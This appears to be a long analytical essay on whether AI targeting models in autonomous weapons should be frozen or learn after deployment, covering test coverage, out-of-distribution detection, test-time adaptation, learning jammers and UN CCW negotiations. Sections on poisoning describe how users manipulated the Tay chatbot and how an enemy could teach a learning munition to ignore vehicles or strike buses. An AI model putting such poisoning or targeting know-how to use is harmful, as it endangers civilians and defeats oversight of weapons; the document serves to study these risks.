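- a summer exercise, filmed by day and at twilight, in clear weather and rain, over open ground and woodland, with the three lightest degrees of concealment (24 combinations);
- a winter trial, filmed by day over open ground, in clear weather and snowfall, with the same three degrees (6 combinations);
- reconnaissance footage from spring and autumn, taken by day in clear weather, over all three backgrounds and with every degree of concealment except the heaviest (24 combinations).

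Together they cover 54 of the 675 combinations, or 8 percent. None of the 54 is among the 225 night combinations, the 180 with fog or the 135 with the heaviest concealment (these groups overlap). More footage from the same sources would not help much, because the drones that collect images usually don't fly in fog, and vehicles that stay hidden don't get photographed. The combinations for built-up areas in winter are also empty, because armies seldom hold exercises among occupied houses.

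The developers also have to fill the grid a second time, with tractors, buses, ambulances and other things that the munition must not attack, because a high score on tanks in fog is no evidence of how it will handle buses in fog. This doubles the work to 1,350 combinations. The second half is easy to neglect, since a contract is more likely to specify how many tanks the munition should find.

For each gap, developers can collect images, generate synthetic ones or remove the combination from the domain. If they exclude night, fog and the heaviest concealment, 264 combinations remain, of which 210 still lack images of armoured vehicles. A combination counts as covered if it has a single example, but estimating its error rate takes many more. Stefani and colleagues state that such coverage shows only that someone tested a region, not that the system behaved correctly there.

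Coverage then becomes part of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The munition's safety case would make roughly these claims: crews launch only inside the domain, the test data cover the domain, the error rate is acceptable in every combination and not just on average, and the munition stops attacking if conditions change after launch. The evidence comes from standing orders, a coverage table, trial results and tests of the onboard monitor. If any claim is false, the argument does not show that the munition is acceptably safe.

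Even in aviation, these pieces are only loosely connected. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA offers only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operations into requirements for a model. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods which concluded that no single method suffices at every level of criticality. Formal proofs, monitors and design restrictions each meet only some of the objectives.

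### An enemy who leaves the domain on purpose

The main objection to carrying the operational design domain (ODD) over from roads to war is that an enemy controls some of the conditions and can adapt to the weapon's limits. A crew can obey a rule against launching at night or in fog, but not a rule against attacking heavily concealed vehicles, because the enemy decides how well to hide them without the crew knowing. Weather does not change in response to a car's limits, whereas an enemy who notices that these munitions never come at night will start moving at night.

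Supervised learning assumes that the training data represent the conditions of use. The Australian Army Research Centre also says this assumption "rarely holds" in defence, where data may be sparse, degraded or deliberately adversarial, and concludes that armies should plan for regular retraining.

Someone who favours freezing can answer that when the enemy moves outside the conditions a munition was certified for, the munition becomes less useful, but bystanders are in added danger only if it keeps attacking there. Their safety therefore depends on how the army has programmed it to behave at the limits of those conditions. If it does nothing in unfamiliar conditions, it fails its crew without adding to the danger for bystanders.

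That seems right if the enemy only wants to survive. An enemy who wants a massacre to publicise might try to make a bus look like a troop carrier in broad daylight, well inside the approved conditions. The answer also requires the munition to detect that it has left those conditions, which is the weakest part of the case.

### Noticing the edge in flight

Some conditions are easy to check. A runtime-assurance monitor can compare the time on the munition's clock, the light level measured by its camera and its estimated position with the permitted ranges. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of monitoring for air taxis.

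Such a monitor covers only the variables someone thought to list. The munition's grid, for example, omits viewing angle, although the angle changes throughout a dive. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), which uses radar images of military targets, notes that targets viewed from a higher angle cast less shadow, which may shift their signatures. Adding four viewing angles would expand the grid from 720 to 2,880 combinations and still leave other variables unlisted.

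Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is an attempt to catch the rest. Software scores how unlike the known data each new input is, and the system rejects inputs that are too strange. A frozen model can do this without changing any parameters. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, give a recent method for models that draw a box around each object. For every box, it takes a list of numbers z that the network has already computed from that part of the image, and measures the distance to the nearest known class:

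d = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of z for class c, and Σ describes how much z normally varies around those averages. The method adjusts d for the area of the box and ranks the result against known objects in boxes of similar size. It compares boxes cut off by the image border only with each other. It flags the object if it is among the strangest 5 percent. With one threshold for all boxes, the test wrongly flagged between 0.05 and 20.1 percent of known objects on one dataset, depending on the group. A munition with a single threshold might therefore reject a far larger share of distant tanks than of near ones, or the reverse.

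In one example, the detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96, but its rank was 0.002, so the test caught the mistake. The test accepted a zebra that looked more like a horse. At a setting meant to keep 95 percent of known objects, the method accepted between 14 and 44 percent of the unknown objects that the detector had mistaken for known ones, depending on the datasets.

Detection methods perform worse when unknown objects closely resemble known ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs that carried one of 1,000 standard labels but showed something else, such as an aquarium fish labelled as an electric ray. They tested a wide range of image models and detection methods. When set to accept 95 percent of images of known objects, every combination also accepted at least 51 percent of the mislabelled photographs. The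 munition's dangerous mistakes are likely to be of this sort, because a tracked excavator, for example, can look like an armoured vehicle. But both studies used ordinary photographs, so the figures for a weapon's camera could be better or worse.

The statistical guarantee in Lee and colleagues' method limits how often the test rejects known objects, provided that the reference images and the new ones come from the same distribution. It doesn't limit how many unknown objects the test accepts. The same-distribution assumption may fail in the first snow of the year, just when a commander would most like to rely on it.

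Separately, *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that the usual scores cannot account for unknown objects that a detector misses entirely. If the model draws no box around an ambulance parked beside a tank, there is no detection to test and no warning, and the warhead may destroy both vehicles.

### Abort, loiter or self-destruct

An automated car that reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for can hand over to a driver or pull over. A munition out of contact with its operator can do neither. As the previous section described, Directive 3000.09 requires it to end an engagement that it cannot complete within its limits, but the directive leaves open what happens to the explosive.

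The munition can abort the attack, fly to a place chosen before launch and crash there. The crew needs to find an area without people, and the munition needs navigation that still works under jamming. Aborting is probably the best default over empty land, but it is harder to arrange in densely populated areas.

Loitering gives the munition another look, which helps if the problem was a passing shadow or one blurred image, but not if night has fallen. Extra looks can also make a wrong attack more likely. Suppose the OOD test wrongly accepts a tractor on 14 percent of looks, and the munition attacks the first time the test accepts a target. Over five independent looks, the chance of an attack is 1 − 0.86⁵, or about 53 percent. The munition should therefore attack only if several looks agree. Even this helps less than it would if the looks were truly independent, because whatever makes the tractor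 resemble a tank from one side may also do so from the other.

Self-destruction keeps the model and the warhead out of enemy hands, but it also scatters fragments over anyone below, so a munition that has strayed over a village should not self-destruct there. Developers could allow self-destruction over some areas and require the munition to fly to the crash site from others. They would need to test these behaviours as carefully as the attack, because the munition will use them in the conditions that the trials covered least.

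A cautious setting also makes the munition reject some real targets. One that keeps 95 percent of known objects rejects 1 real tank in 20, even inside the domain, and crews who see munitions turn away from tanks will ask for a looser setting. Each looser setting makes the munition accept more tractors as targets. If officials approved the munition at one setting, changing that setting in the field takes it outside the approval, even though the model is unchanged.

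### Attempts to write domains for military systems

Since 2025 several organisations have tried to apply this kind of discipline to defence, mostly at a general level. The European Defence Agency's white paper on trustworthy AI (2025) includes a taxonomy for defence. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* (2026), which covers defence, aeronautics and space, lists characterising a system's operational domain as a foundation of engineering, alongside safety, security and ethics. Thales sells such systems, so the paper is better evidence of what a large supplier considers good practice than of what it does on each contract.

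Yamada and Schaefer (2025) argue in *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost* that the U.S. armed forces still lack a common standard for autonomy, which they see as a layered capability "always shaped by mission context". If they are right about the context, someone still has to compare the domain written for a type of weapon with each mission. The crew of the example munition would need a short version of the 264 combinations that it could check against the weather report and the map in a few minutes.

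No army appears to have published a completed domain for a particular weapon. Armies have good reason to keep the document secret, since it would show an enemy where and when the weapon does not work. But secrecy prevents outsiders from seeing which combinations of conditions the developers left empty, or whether anyone collected pictures of, for example, buses in the snow.

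## The case for models that adapt in the field

Advocates of models that adapt in the field start with conditions that nobody thought to list. Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023) reports an example from Red Flag, an Air Force combat exercise, as told by Col. Joshua Koslov, then commander of the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing. The wing writes the mission data files that aircraft carry, which list known threats and countermeasures. A unit of older US fighters "lost" several aircraft when the simulated enemy used a threat missing from the fighters' files. The wing sent a corrected file in time for the next mission, but the unit didn't know it had one, flew without it and lost again. The day after that, with the file loaded, the aircraft survived. The example munition would have had no later mission, so a corrected file could not have helped it.

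### Slow updates and cut links

The wing used to update F-15s and B-52s every three months. Koslov wanted to update them within three hours of a pilot detecting a new threat. He called that goal a moonshot in 2023, but a year later he thought it was within reach, according to Losey (2024), in *US Air Force says it’s on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates*.

Three hours may still be too slow. In *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND Corporation study, Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) concluded that aircraft must reprogram within seconds to minutes to counter the most advanced threats. They urged the Air Force to start work on machine learning that adapts in flight. The engineer Karen Haigh, quoted in Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial*, says that unfamiliar emitters (radars and other transmitters)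 "can be lethal in sub-minute time frames". Reprogramming that goes through a laboratory in Florida cannot be done that quickly.

Data links can also delay updates. Koslov expected an update to need terabytes of data from the front, and a single terabyte takes more than nine days to send at 10 megabits a second. His successor, Col. Larry Fenner, raised the same problem in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Electronic Warfare Chief Sees Limits to AI* for the Pacific, where the data would have to travel a very long way while China tried to cut the connection.

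Both colonels want faster updates, but that does not mean they want a system that rewrites itself. Koslov said in 2023 that a box that reprograms itself was "pretty far away" and that people would have to stay involved until then. Fenner said in November 2024 that no component on an aircraft could do all the work his staff do in the rear. Their evidence supports the claim that updates are too slow, but it supports replacing frozen versions quickly at least as well as it supports online learning.

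Haigh goes further and holds that a system that does not learn after deployment is not cognitive at all. "I don’t want my EW [electronic warfare] system to be an idiot," she says in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), meaning one that repeats what has just failed. In *Cognitive RF Systems* (2026), she argues that if the model changes after deployment, testers must validate the learning process as well as the factory model. They might show the system 50 unfamiliar radars and record how many examples it needs to learn each one and how much worse it gets at the old ones. Haigh is a consultant in this field and stands to gain from its growth, but she also advises armies to take small steps.

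Wu Zhijian (吴志建, 2026) makes a similar case in *人工智能擦亮“千里眼”*, an article in the People's Liberation Army's newspaper. Wu argues that radars with preset parameters cope poorly with changing interference, and wants radars that collect echoes and jamming signals and train on them during battle. Wu does not name a radar that does this.

For the example munition, the argument also applies to bystanders. When snow makes a frozen model less accurate, some of the vehicles it misidentifies are buses. Turning away from unfamiliar scenes would help, but as the previous section described, detection methods fail to flag many of the objects that most resemble targets. If adaptation would bring the error rate back down, a rule against it would also lead to deaths. However, Haigh and the two colonels argue from threats to their own side, and the case for protecting civilians depends on whether adaptation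 makes the model less likely to mistake civilian vehicles for targets.

### What a model can learn from in flight

The simplest method is to continue training. After each image, or every few images, the onboard computer takes the same gradient step that developers took in the laboratory. Each step needs a correct label, which an operator could supply while the link lasts, or a second sensor could. The munition could also generate some labels as it approaches a vehicle. If the model classifies the vehicle as a tractor with high confidence at 200 metres, the tracking software can attach that label to the blurred images of the same vehicle from 1,000 metres. A one-way munition can learn this way only from vehicles that it inspects and does not attack.

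Full training also takes memory. A network with 10 million parameters at 4 bytes each needs 40 megabytes to store them and another 40 for their gradients, plus room for the intermediate results of every image in the training step. Deep networks also can't learn from a single example, so Haigh proposes retraining only the last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into class scores. Engineers train the whole network before the mission, then freeze the other layers. If there are 512 internal numbers and 10 classes, the last layer has 512 × 10 + 10 = 5,130 parameters, about 0.05 percent of the network, and a small chip can retrain it quickly. Retraining still requires labels, and the last layer can learn only distinctions that the frozen layers already pick up.

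Test-time adaptation does without labels. The model adjusts itself to the unlabelled images that it meets in use, and the best-known method is the one that Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced. It minimises the entropy of the model's predictions:

H = − Σ_c p_c · log p_c

Here p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. The entropy H is zero when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability is spread over more classes, so minimising H makes the model's predictions more confident. Suppose the munition's model gives a vehicle probabilities of 0.6 for "armoured vehicle", 0.3 for "truck" and 0.1 for "tractor". The entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.90. If an adjustment changes the probabilities to 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the entropy falls to 0.39. The formula does not include the correct label, so the entropy falls by the same amount even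 if the vehicle is a truck and the adjustment has made the model more confident in the wrong class.

The method can still work because confident predictions are more often right, on average. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) gives the usual reasoning, that many shifts lower a model's confidence without changing its top choice. Tent goes through the images in batches:

1. At each normalisation layer, which rescales the numbers passing through the network, the computer replaces the mean μ and spread σ stored from training with those of the current batch.
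2. The layer computes x′ = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β, and the network produces its predictions.
3. The computer works backwards through the network to find how γ and β affect the entropy, and nudges them to reduce it. They make up less than 1 percent of the parameters, and everything else stays fixed.
4. The new values apply from the next batch.

The method adds one backward pass per image to the ordinary forward pass. On small photographs with the severest artificial corruption, such as noise or blur, Wang and colleagues cut the error rate from 40.8 to 14.3 percent. Recomputing the means and spreads alone, with no gradient steps, cut it to 17.3 percent, so the simplest part of the method accounted for most of the improvement. In that test, the model could go over the images again after adapting, which a munition could seldom do. On a larger set of corrupted photographs, with the model adapting as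 the images arrived, the error rate was 44.0 percent, against 49.9 percent with recomputed means and spreads alone.

Adaptation can also make a model less accurate. Wang and colleagues applied a model trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, and adaptation raised its error from 71.3 to 79.8 percent. According to *EviATTA* (2026), a model's confidence becomes unreliable under distribution shift, so a method that learns from that confidence accumulates errors. Such a method may work well for a modest change such as haze, but may not for a vehicle under a disguise nobody has seen before. This is a problem for weapons because advocates of adaptation talk most about the second case.

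A munition also has trouble collecting the varied images that Tent relies on. The easiest way to cut the entropy of a single prediction is to put all the probability on the class that is already ahead. Tent avoids this by adapting to many different images at once, 64 at a time in the larger test. A munition following one vehicle at 30 frames a second collects 64 images in about two seconds, but they are nearly identical, so using a batch probably does little to prevent the problem.

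To limit the damage, most later methods learn only from images on which the model is already fairly confident, because uncertain ones give noisy updates. However, *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) cites work in which even confident predictions proved unreliable for adaptation. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) examines whether one such filtered method still behaves like entropy minimisation or more like a plain update of the statistics. *HyperTTA* (2025), which classifies images taken in many wavelengths, restores the model's original values before each batch. This prevents drift but also keeps the model from building on what it learned from earlier batches.

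In other methods, the model generates its own labels, called pseudo-labels, often by comparing its answers on several altered copies of an image. With 16 copies, one label takes 16 passes through the network, and *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* describes the computation required as a limit on real use. *EviATTA* and *WISE-ATTA* have a person label a few selected images, which is sensible for a medical scanner, but a munition under radio silence can't send images to a person for labeling.

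A model can adapt without changing its parameters. *EdgeSync* (2025) mentions LAME, a method that adjusts only the model's outputs. A model that uses such a method is still frozen in the strict sense, but the label it gives one vehicle can depend on what else it has just seen. A tester who checks only that the parameters are unchanged would miss that dependence.

Continual learning with replay addresses forgetting. A model that trains on snow for an hour may get worse in sunshine, because the same parameters serve both. The computer therefore stores old labelled images and mixes some into every batch, to preserve the model's accuracy on them while it learns from the new ones. The new images need a training signal from another source. The store needs little space, about 150 megabytes for 1,000 uncompressed colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, but an enemy who recovers an unexploded weapon also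 recovers the images. If half of each batch is old, the computing per new image doubles.

Drones can also share what they learn through federated learning, the method in the Scaleout and AI Verse partnership. The group averages the drones' parameters, giving more weight to drones that saw more:

θ_shared = Σ_k (n_k / n) · θ_k

where n_k is the number of images drone k learned from and n is the total. The average adds no new source of truth, so each drone still needs its own labels or its own confidence to learn from, and one drone's mistake reaches the others. But a munition that is about to be destroyed can pass its lessons on, and a drone that films a strike can tell the rest what the target turned out to be. The averaging itself takes little computing. Over a jammed link carrying 10 kilobits a second, a last layer of 5,130 parameters takes about 16 seconds to send and the full 10 million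 nearly nine hours. Haigh's experience with sharing radio observations among allies suggests that the link may not be the worst of it. "The permissions to share are more difficult than the technology to share," she told JED.

### Jammers that learn

Militaries have pursued adaptation in the field furthest in electronic warfare. To jam a radar, an aircraft has traditionally had to identify it and then look up a countermeasure. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme because this approach fails against radars that can change their signals through software. The programme aimed to generate countermeasures to unknown radars in real time, in the field. A sister programme, Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare, applied AI to the same kind of problem, as DARPA's Paul Tilghman explained to AFCEA, an association for military communications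 and electronics.

The jammer first separates the unfamiliar signal from all the others and estimates what the radar is doing. It picks a technique, transmits, and compares the effect with what it expected. Then it updates its estimate of how well that technique works, for instance by

Q_new = Q_old + α · (r − Q_old)

where Q is the estimated chance of success, r is 1 if the radar lost its track and 0 if it did not, and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose technique A starts at 0.8 and technique B at 0.5, and α is 0.4. After one failure A drops to 0.8 + 0.4 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.48, and the jammer switches to B. The arithmetic is trivial for any chip; the heavy computing goes into analysing the signals. DARPA took that part seriously enough to announce a programme in 2022 for onboard processors that could handle unfamiliar radio signals, as DARPA (2022) described. A radio trying to get through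 jamming can learn in much the same way. Popular Science's *BAE Systems Wants To Defeat Jammers With Thinking Machines* describes a design that remembers whatever lowers the bit-error rate, the share of bits that arrive wrong.

In 2016 DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, told Congress that the agency was using AI to learn what an enemy radar was doing and create a new jamming profile on the fly, according to The National Interest's *Revealed* (2016). BAE Systems, the contractor, later reported that its system had countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test environment. Mönch's *DARPA’s Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project* quotes the company as planning to test it next against the most advanced US radars.

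The move from laboratory to squadron has been slow. The US Navy's EA-18G Growler, a carrier jet built to jam radars, is due to get Reactive Electronic Attack Measures, a feature that uses machine learning against unknown radars. ADBR's *Machine learning, next-gen jammers to keep the EA-18G at the forefront* (2019) put the first contract, from April 2018, at $7.26 million. The upgrade that contains the feature was still in development in February 2025, according to Janes' *USN's Next Generation Jammer aims to field digital-era electronic attack* (2025). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Major avionics upgrades to Navy EA-18G Growler electronic warfare (EW) jet* (2026) reported that the Navy placed a further $60.1 million order in March 2026, with work to finish by February 2029, almost eleven years after the first contract. None of these accounts specifies whether the model's parameters change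 in flight, and a frozen model can also respond to an unknown radar if it resembles ones the model trained on.

US forces have demonstrably made reprogramming by people faster. The Air Force's Angry Kitten jamming pod flew 30 sorties in a test at China Lake, California. Engineers updated its software within hours of seeing how it performed and verified the improvement in flight the next day, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Angry Kitten’ EW Pod Tested on Search-and-Rescue HC-130* noted that a March 2026 photograph shows the pod on an F-16 during Operation Epic Fury, so it may have seen combat. *Mid-flight software updates on jet fighter open door for new generation* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2021) describes how the Air Force sent new electronic-warfare software to an F-16C in the air, but that update also came from outside the aircraft.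 Fenner's wing had halved its reprogramming time in some cases by September 2025. Its staff build, test and refine the jamming signals themselves, according to Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025).

### Whether the exemption explains it

Directive 3000.09 exempts systems that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment from two rounds of senior approval, and a jammer that learns would usually qualify. The exemption probably helped adaptation take hold in electronic warfare first, since it gives programme offices one less reason to avoid an unpredictable design.

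But the semi-autonomous exemption also covers many homing munitions, and they are not known for learning in flight. The testing rules in Section 3 apply to jammers as well. Wu, writing for an army that the directive does not bind, also assigns online learning to radar work.

The feedback seems to be the better explanation. A jammer can try a technique, detect the radar's response within moments and try another, while a munition gets no comparable feedback before it strikes. The aircraft usually returns with its recordings, so engineers can study and erase what the system learned. A jammer's mistakes are also less harmful, although one that picks the wrong signal could still blind a civilian radar or leave a crew exposed to a missile.

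### Does any fielded weapon learn?

No fielded lethal weapon is publicly known to change its model's parameters in use. In 2017 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that machine learning in weapons was still experimental because it made them hard to predict, according to the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017). That finding is out of date for machine learning in general. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes AI as already part of a growing number of deployed weapon systems, and contrasts these with older autonomous weapons that are typically "rule-based and non-adaptive". A frozen image model doesn't fit either group, because its rules weren't written by hand and it doesn't adapt.

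Reports on autonomous weapons often confuse autonomy with learning in the field. In August 2026 a Red Cross official told reporters that autonomous weapons were already in use on the battlefield (Al-Monitor, 2026), but a weapon can choose its own targets with a model that never changes. GIGA, a German research institute, writes that machine-learning systems "evolve unpredictably during deployment", which can happen with online learning but not with a frozen model.

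Haigh would object that armies accepted learning in the field long ago, since she counts the Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking targets, as machine learning. She has a point, because the filter's behaviour depends on the data it has processed, and nobody demands a new approval each time it updates. But like the example munition's tracking filter, it doesn't change what the model classifies as a target.

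Sellers of "self-learning" drones benefit from the same vagueness. The phrase can mean that the maker used machine learning, that engineers retrain the model on combat footage, or that the drone changes its own parameters in flight. The headline about Scaleout and AI Verse didn't make clear which meaning applied. A maker whose drones do learn in flight should be able to state which parameters change, when they change and what signal is used to detect errors. Captured drones would be better evidence than marketing material. If two of them had the same software version but different parameters, at least one had probably changed its parameters in flight.

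## The case against learning after deployment

Opponents of learning after deployment mostly accept that frozen models become outdated. They object that once a weapon revises its own criteria for identifying a target, the checks that made it acceptable no longer cover it, and this happens when nobody can inspect it. They give several separate reasons, some much stronger than others.

### The approved model and the one in use

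Suppose officials approve the example munition after trials in which it dived at 1 of 200 tractors. If it then learns from the vehicles it passes, that error rate applies only to the model it had at takeoff. The new rate may well be lower, as advocates of adaptation expect, but nobody has measured it.

A frozen model's test results also go out of date, for example in the first snow of the year, and this is the best reply to the case against learning after deployment. But testers can film vehicles in the snow, run the model on the footage and get a new result that holds for every munition in the depot. They can't do the same for an adapted version that existed for forty minutes and was destroyed with the warhead.

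### A weapon that seldom finds out whether it was right

Suppose a batch of 60 munitions inspects 1,000 vehicles and attacks 50 armoured vehicles and 10 farm vehicles. Each attack destroys the munition that made it, so the batch can pass on to munitions still flying only what it learned from the 940 vehicles it let go. That data doesn't include the ten mistaken attacks, so learning from it cannot correct those mistakes directly.

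The 940 are also poor training data. The munition described in the previous section labels a blurred vehicle by looking again from close up. If the enemy has a new disguise that still works at 200 metres, the munition will label a disguised tank as harmless and train on that label. It then gets worse at recognising tanks in that disguise, which is the problem adaptation was supposed to fix.

Footage of the strikes from a second drone would help a model learn in the field, as would labels from an operator while a link lasts. But a drone that can radio its assessment to other munitions can often also send the footage to engineers, who could retrain the model and test it before the next launch.

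### Forgetting

Training a neural network on something new can erase what it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it answered them all, then on the 17 that involve a two. After a single round of training on the twos, it could no longer answer the ones properly.

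A toy version of the munition's model makes the mechanism visible. Let it score each vehicle on two features between 0 and 1, the boxiness of the outline (b) and the amount of caterpillar track in view (t):

score = w_b · b + w_t · t

A tank has b = 1 and t = 1, and should score 1. A crawler tractor half hidden by crops has b = 1 and t = 0.5, and should score 0. At launch both weights are 0.5, so the tank scores 1.0 and the tractor 0.75, which is too high. Now the munition learns, from the tractor alone, that this was a mistake. With half the squared error as the cost and a step size of 0.8, one gradient step changes the weights as follows:

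w_b = 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.75 × 1 = −0.1

w_t = 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.2

The tractor now scores 0, as it should. The tank scores 0.1.

The model could have fit both examples, since weights of −1 and 2 give the tank 1 and the tractor 0. A developer who retrained on both would find those weights. The munition did not find them because no tank was in front of it when it updated its weights.

Real networks have far more parameters and usually forget less abruptly. How much they forget depends on how similar the old and new cases are. Losing the ability to recognize tanks makes a munition useless, but it becomes dangerous if it spends hours over a front line with no civilian traffic and can no longer recognize buses.

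Partial remedies, such as replaying stored images and freezing most layers (described in the previous section), reduce forgetting. However, a store of 1,000 images will not contain every kind of bus, and the model can stay accurate on the stored images while getting worse on others. Regression testing is meant to catch such losses after offline retraining, but nobody runs it in flight.

### An enemy who picks the lessons

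An enemy can fool a frozen model without changing it, but a learning model that is fooled may carry the error into its next decision. Feeding a model misleading data so that it learns the wrong thing is called poisoning.

The best-known civilian case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users worked together to make it post racist remarks, and Microsoft took it down within a day. Tay's users had to make a special effort to influence it, but a wartime enemy normally controls much of what a munition's camera sees. The enemy might try to teach the munition to ignore his vehicles, or to hit a bus or a friendly unit, a possibility that Senator Gallego raised with the Pentagon.

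Advocates of adaptation can rightly point out that an enemy can also poison the footage used for offline retraining, because it comes from the same battlefield. Armies that retrain every few weeks should worry about this. But engineers who retrain offline have time to discard suspicious footage and can test the new model on images the enemy never touched.

The longer a weapon flies, the more time an enemy has to influence what it learns. Ukrainian drones that recognise targets only over the last kilometre give an enemy about half a minute to do this, while a munition that searches for targets can give him 14 hours.

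### Copies that drift apart

Take a reusable version of the munition, which flies home if it finds nothing and keeps what it has learned. After a month, an army with 4,000 of them has up to 4,000 different models. Suppose 40 have picked up a dangerous habit. If inspectors draw 20 at random, the chance that they miss all 40 is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

With a frozen model the question doesn't come up, because one copy of the model stands for all of them.

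The objection that copies drift apart is the weakest of the technical ones. The army can wipe each munition's memory before every launch, which limits the drift to what one flight can cause but discards most of what the munitions learned. Differences between copies can also help, because a trick that defeats a captured munition may not work on the next one.

### Who answers for the strike

Suppose a munition that has been learning for an hour hits a bus. The maker can show that the model it delivered would not have attacked the bus, and the crew can show that it launched inside the approved area, but the strike has destroyed the updated parameters that the munition used to select its target.

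The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that nobody controls a learning machine enough to answer for everything it does. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007 and concluded that it would be wrong to use them in war. In 2013 the legal scholar Michael Schmitt replied to critics of these weapons that a person still decides to use them, and the law can hold that person to account.

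Governments have also argued about accountability since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), told Reuters that some states want new rules to bridge gaps in accountability, as ThePrint reported. The group's working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), states that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Campaigners doubt that this statement is enough, and the coalition Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control.

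Schmitt seems right that the law will still have someone to hold responsible. Launching a weapon that rewrites its own targeting is a human decision, and a reckless one if the crew has no idea what the weapon might learn. But when a weapon learns after deployment, an investigator would lack evidence of what the crew could have foreseen, which a prosecutor needs to prove recklessness. For a frozen model, the results of pre-deployment testing provide much of that evidence.

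### What a weapon review can cover

Untested versions also raise a legal concern. Article 36 requires states that are party to the Protocol to determine, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The 1987 Red Cross commentary bases that judgment on the weapon's normal use, as reviewers anticipate it at the time, so a review can cover only foreseeable effects. A government lawyer can ask how often a frozen model mistakes a tractor for a tank in the conditions where the army will use it, but would have to ask the same about every version a learning model might become.

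A government could treat the learning procedure as part of the weapon and review it once, along with any limits the maker has built in. That works if the limits are tight enough for testers to say what changes they allow. Otherwise, each important change makes a weapon that nobody has reviewed. The UN draft would have states review modifications with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. This provision was probably meant for changes made by engineers. If it also covers changes that a weapon makes to itself, a munition out of contact can't comply, because nobody can review those changes during flight. A strict reading of Directive 3000.09 leads to the same conclusion.

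The draft only recommends review. At a consultation in January 2026, a few participants wanted to make it an obligation, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. A few also pointed out that developers update AI systems continuously, and wanted changes to trigger new training and technical support for users.

Freezing the model doesn't fully settle what a reviewer has to review. In September 2026 the expert group defined an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and components "operating together". The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network, one sensor may find the target today and a different one tomorrow. The combination that counts as the weapon can therefore change with circumstances even if every model in the network is frozen, and it may not be possible to specify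 that combination in advance.

### The UN clause on real-time machine learning

The December 2025 draft from the UN talks says states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" change its own mission parameters unless a human steps in, and it expressly includes changes made through "real-time machine learning". This is about as close as the talks have come to a rule against online learning, and it has several gaps.

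"Mission parameters" most naturally means the things a crew sets, such as the type of target, the area and the time limit, rather than the parameters of the model. A munition ordered to attack armoured vehicles could gradually learn to classify tractors as armoured vehicles without any change to its orders. The mention of machine learning suggests that the drafters wanted to cover this case, but a government could choose to read the clause as not covering it. Some participants in the January consultation were uneasy about the word "significantly", which leaves room for small changes that add up, and the word "should" makes the clause voluntary.

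Later drafts may have been tighter. On September 1, 2026, Bonnie Docherty told the expert group that states should keep a guarantee that only a human can change a weapon's "target and mission parameters", according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Adding the target helps, since a munition that redefines "armoured vehicle" has arguably changed its target. Two days later, In den Bosch told delegates that he now used "material" throughout because words like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It isn't obvious that "material" is much clearer, since an engineer couldn't tell from either word whether a change of label on 1 percent of images is too much.

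A broader prohibition in the same draft might matter more. It would forbid the use of autonomous weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit the weapons' effects in an attack as the law of war requires. An army that let a munition learn without limits would struggle to show that it could anticipate those effects. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep this prohibition, along with requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable.

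The expert group adopted its nonbinding report by consensus on September 4. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had forced late deletions and "partly fundamental changes", according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

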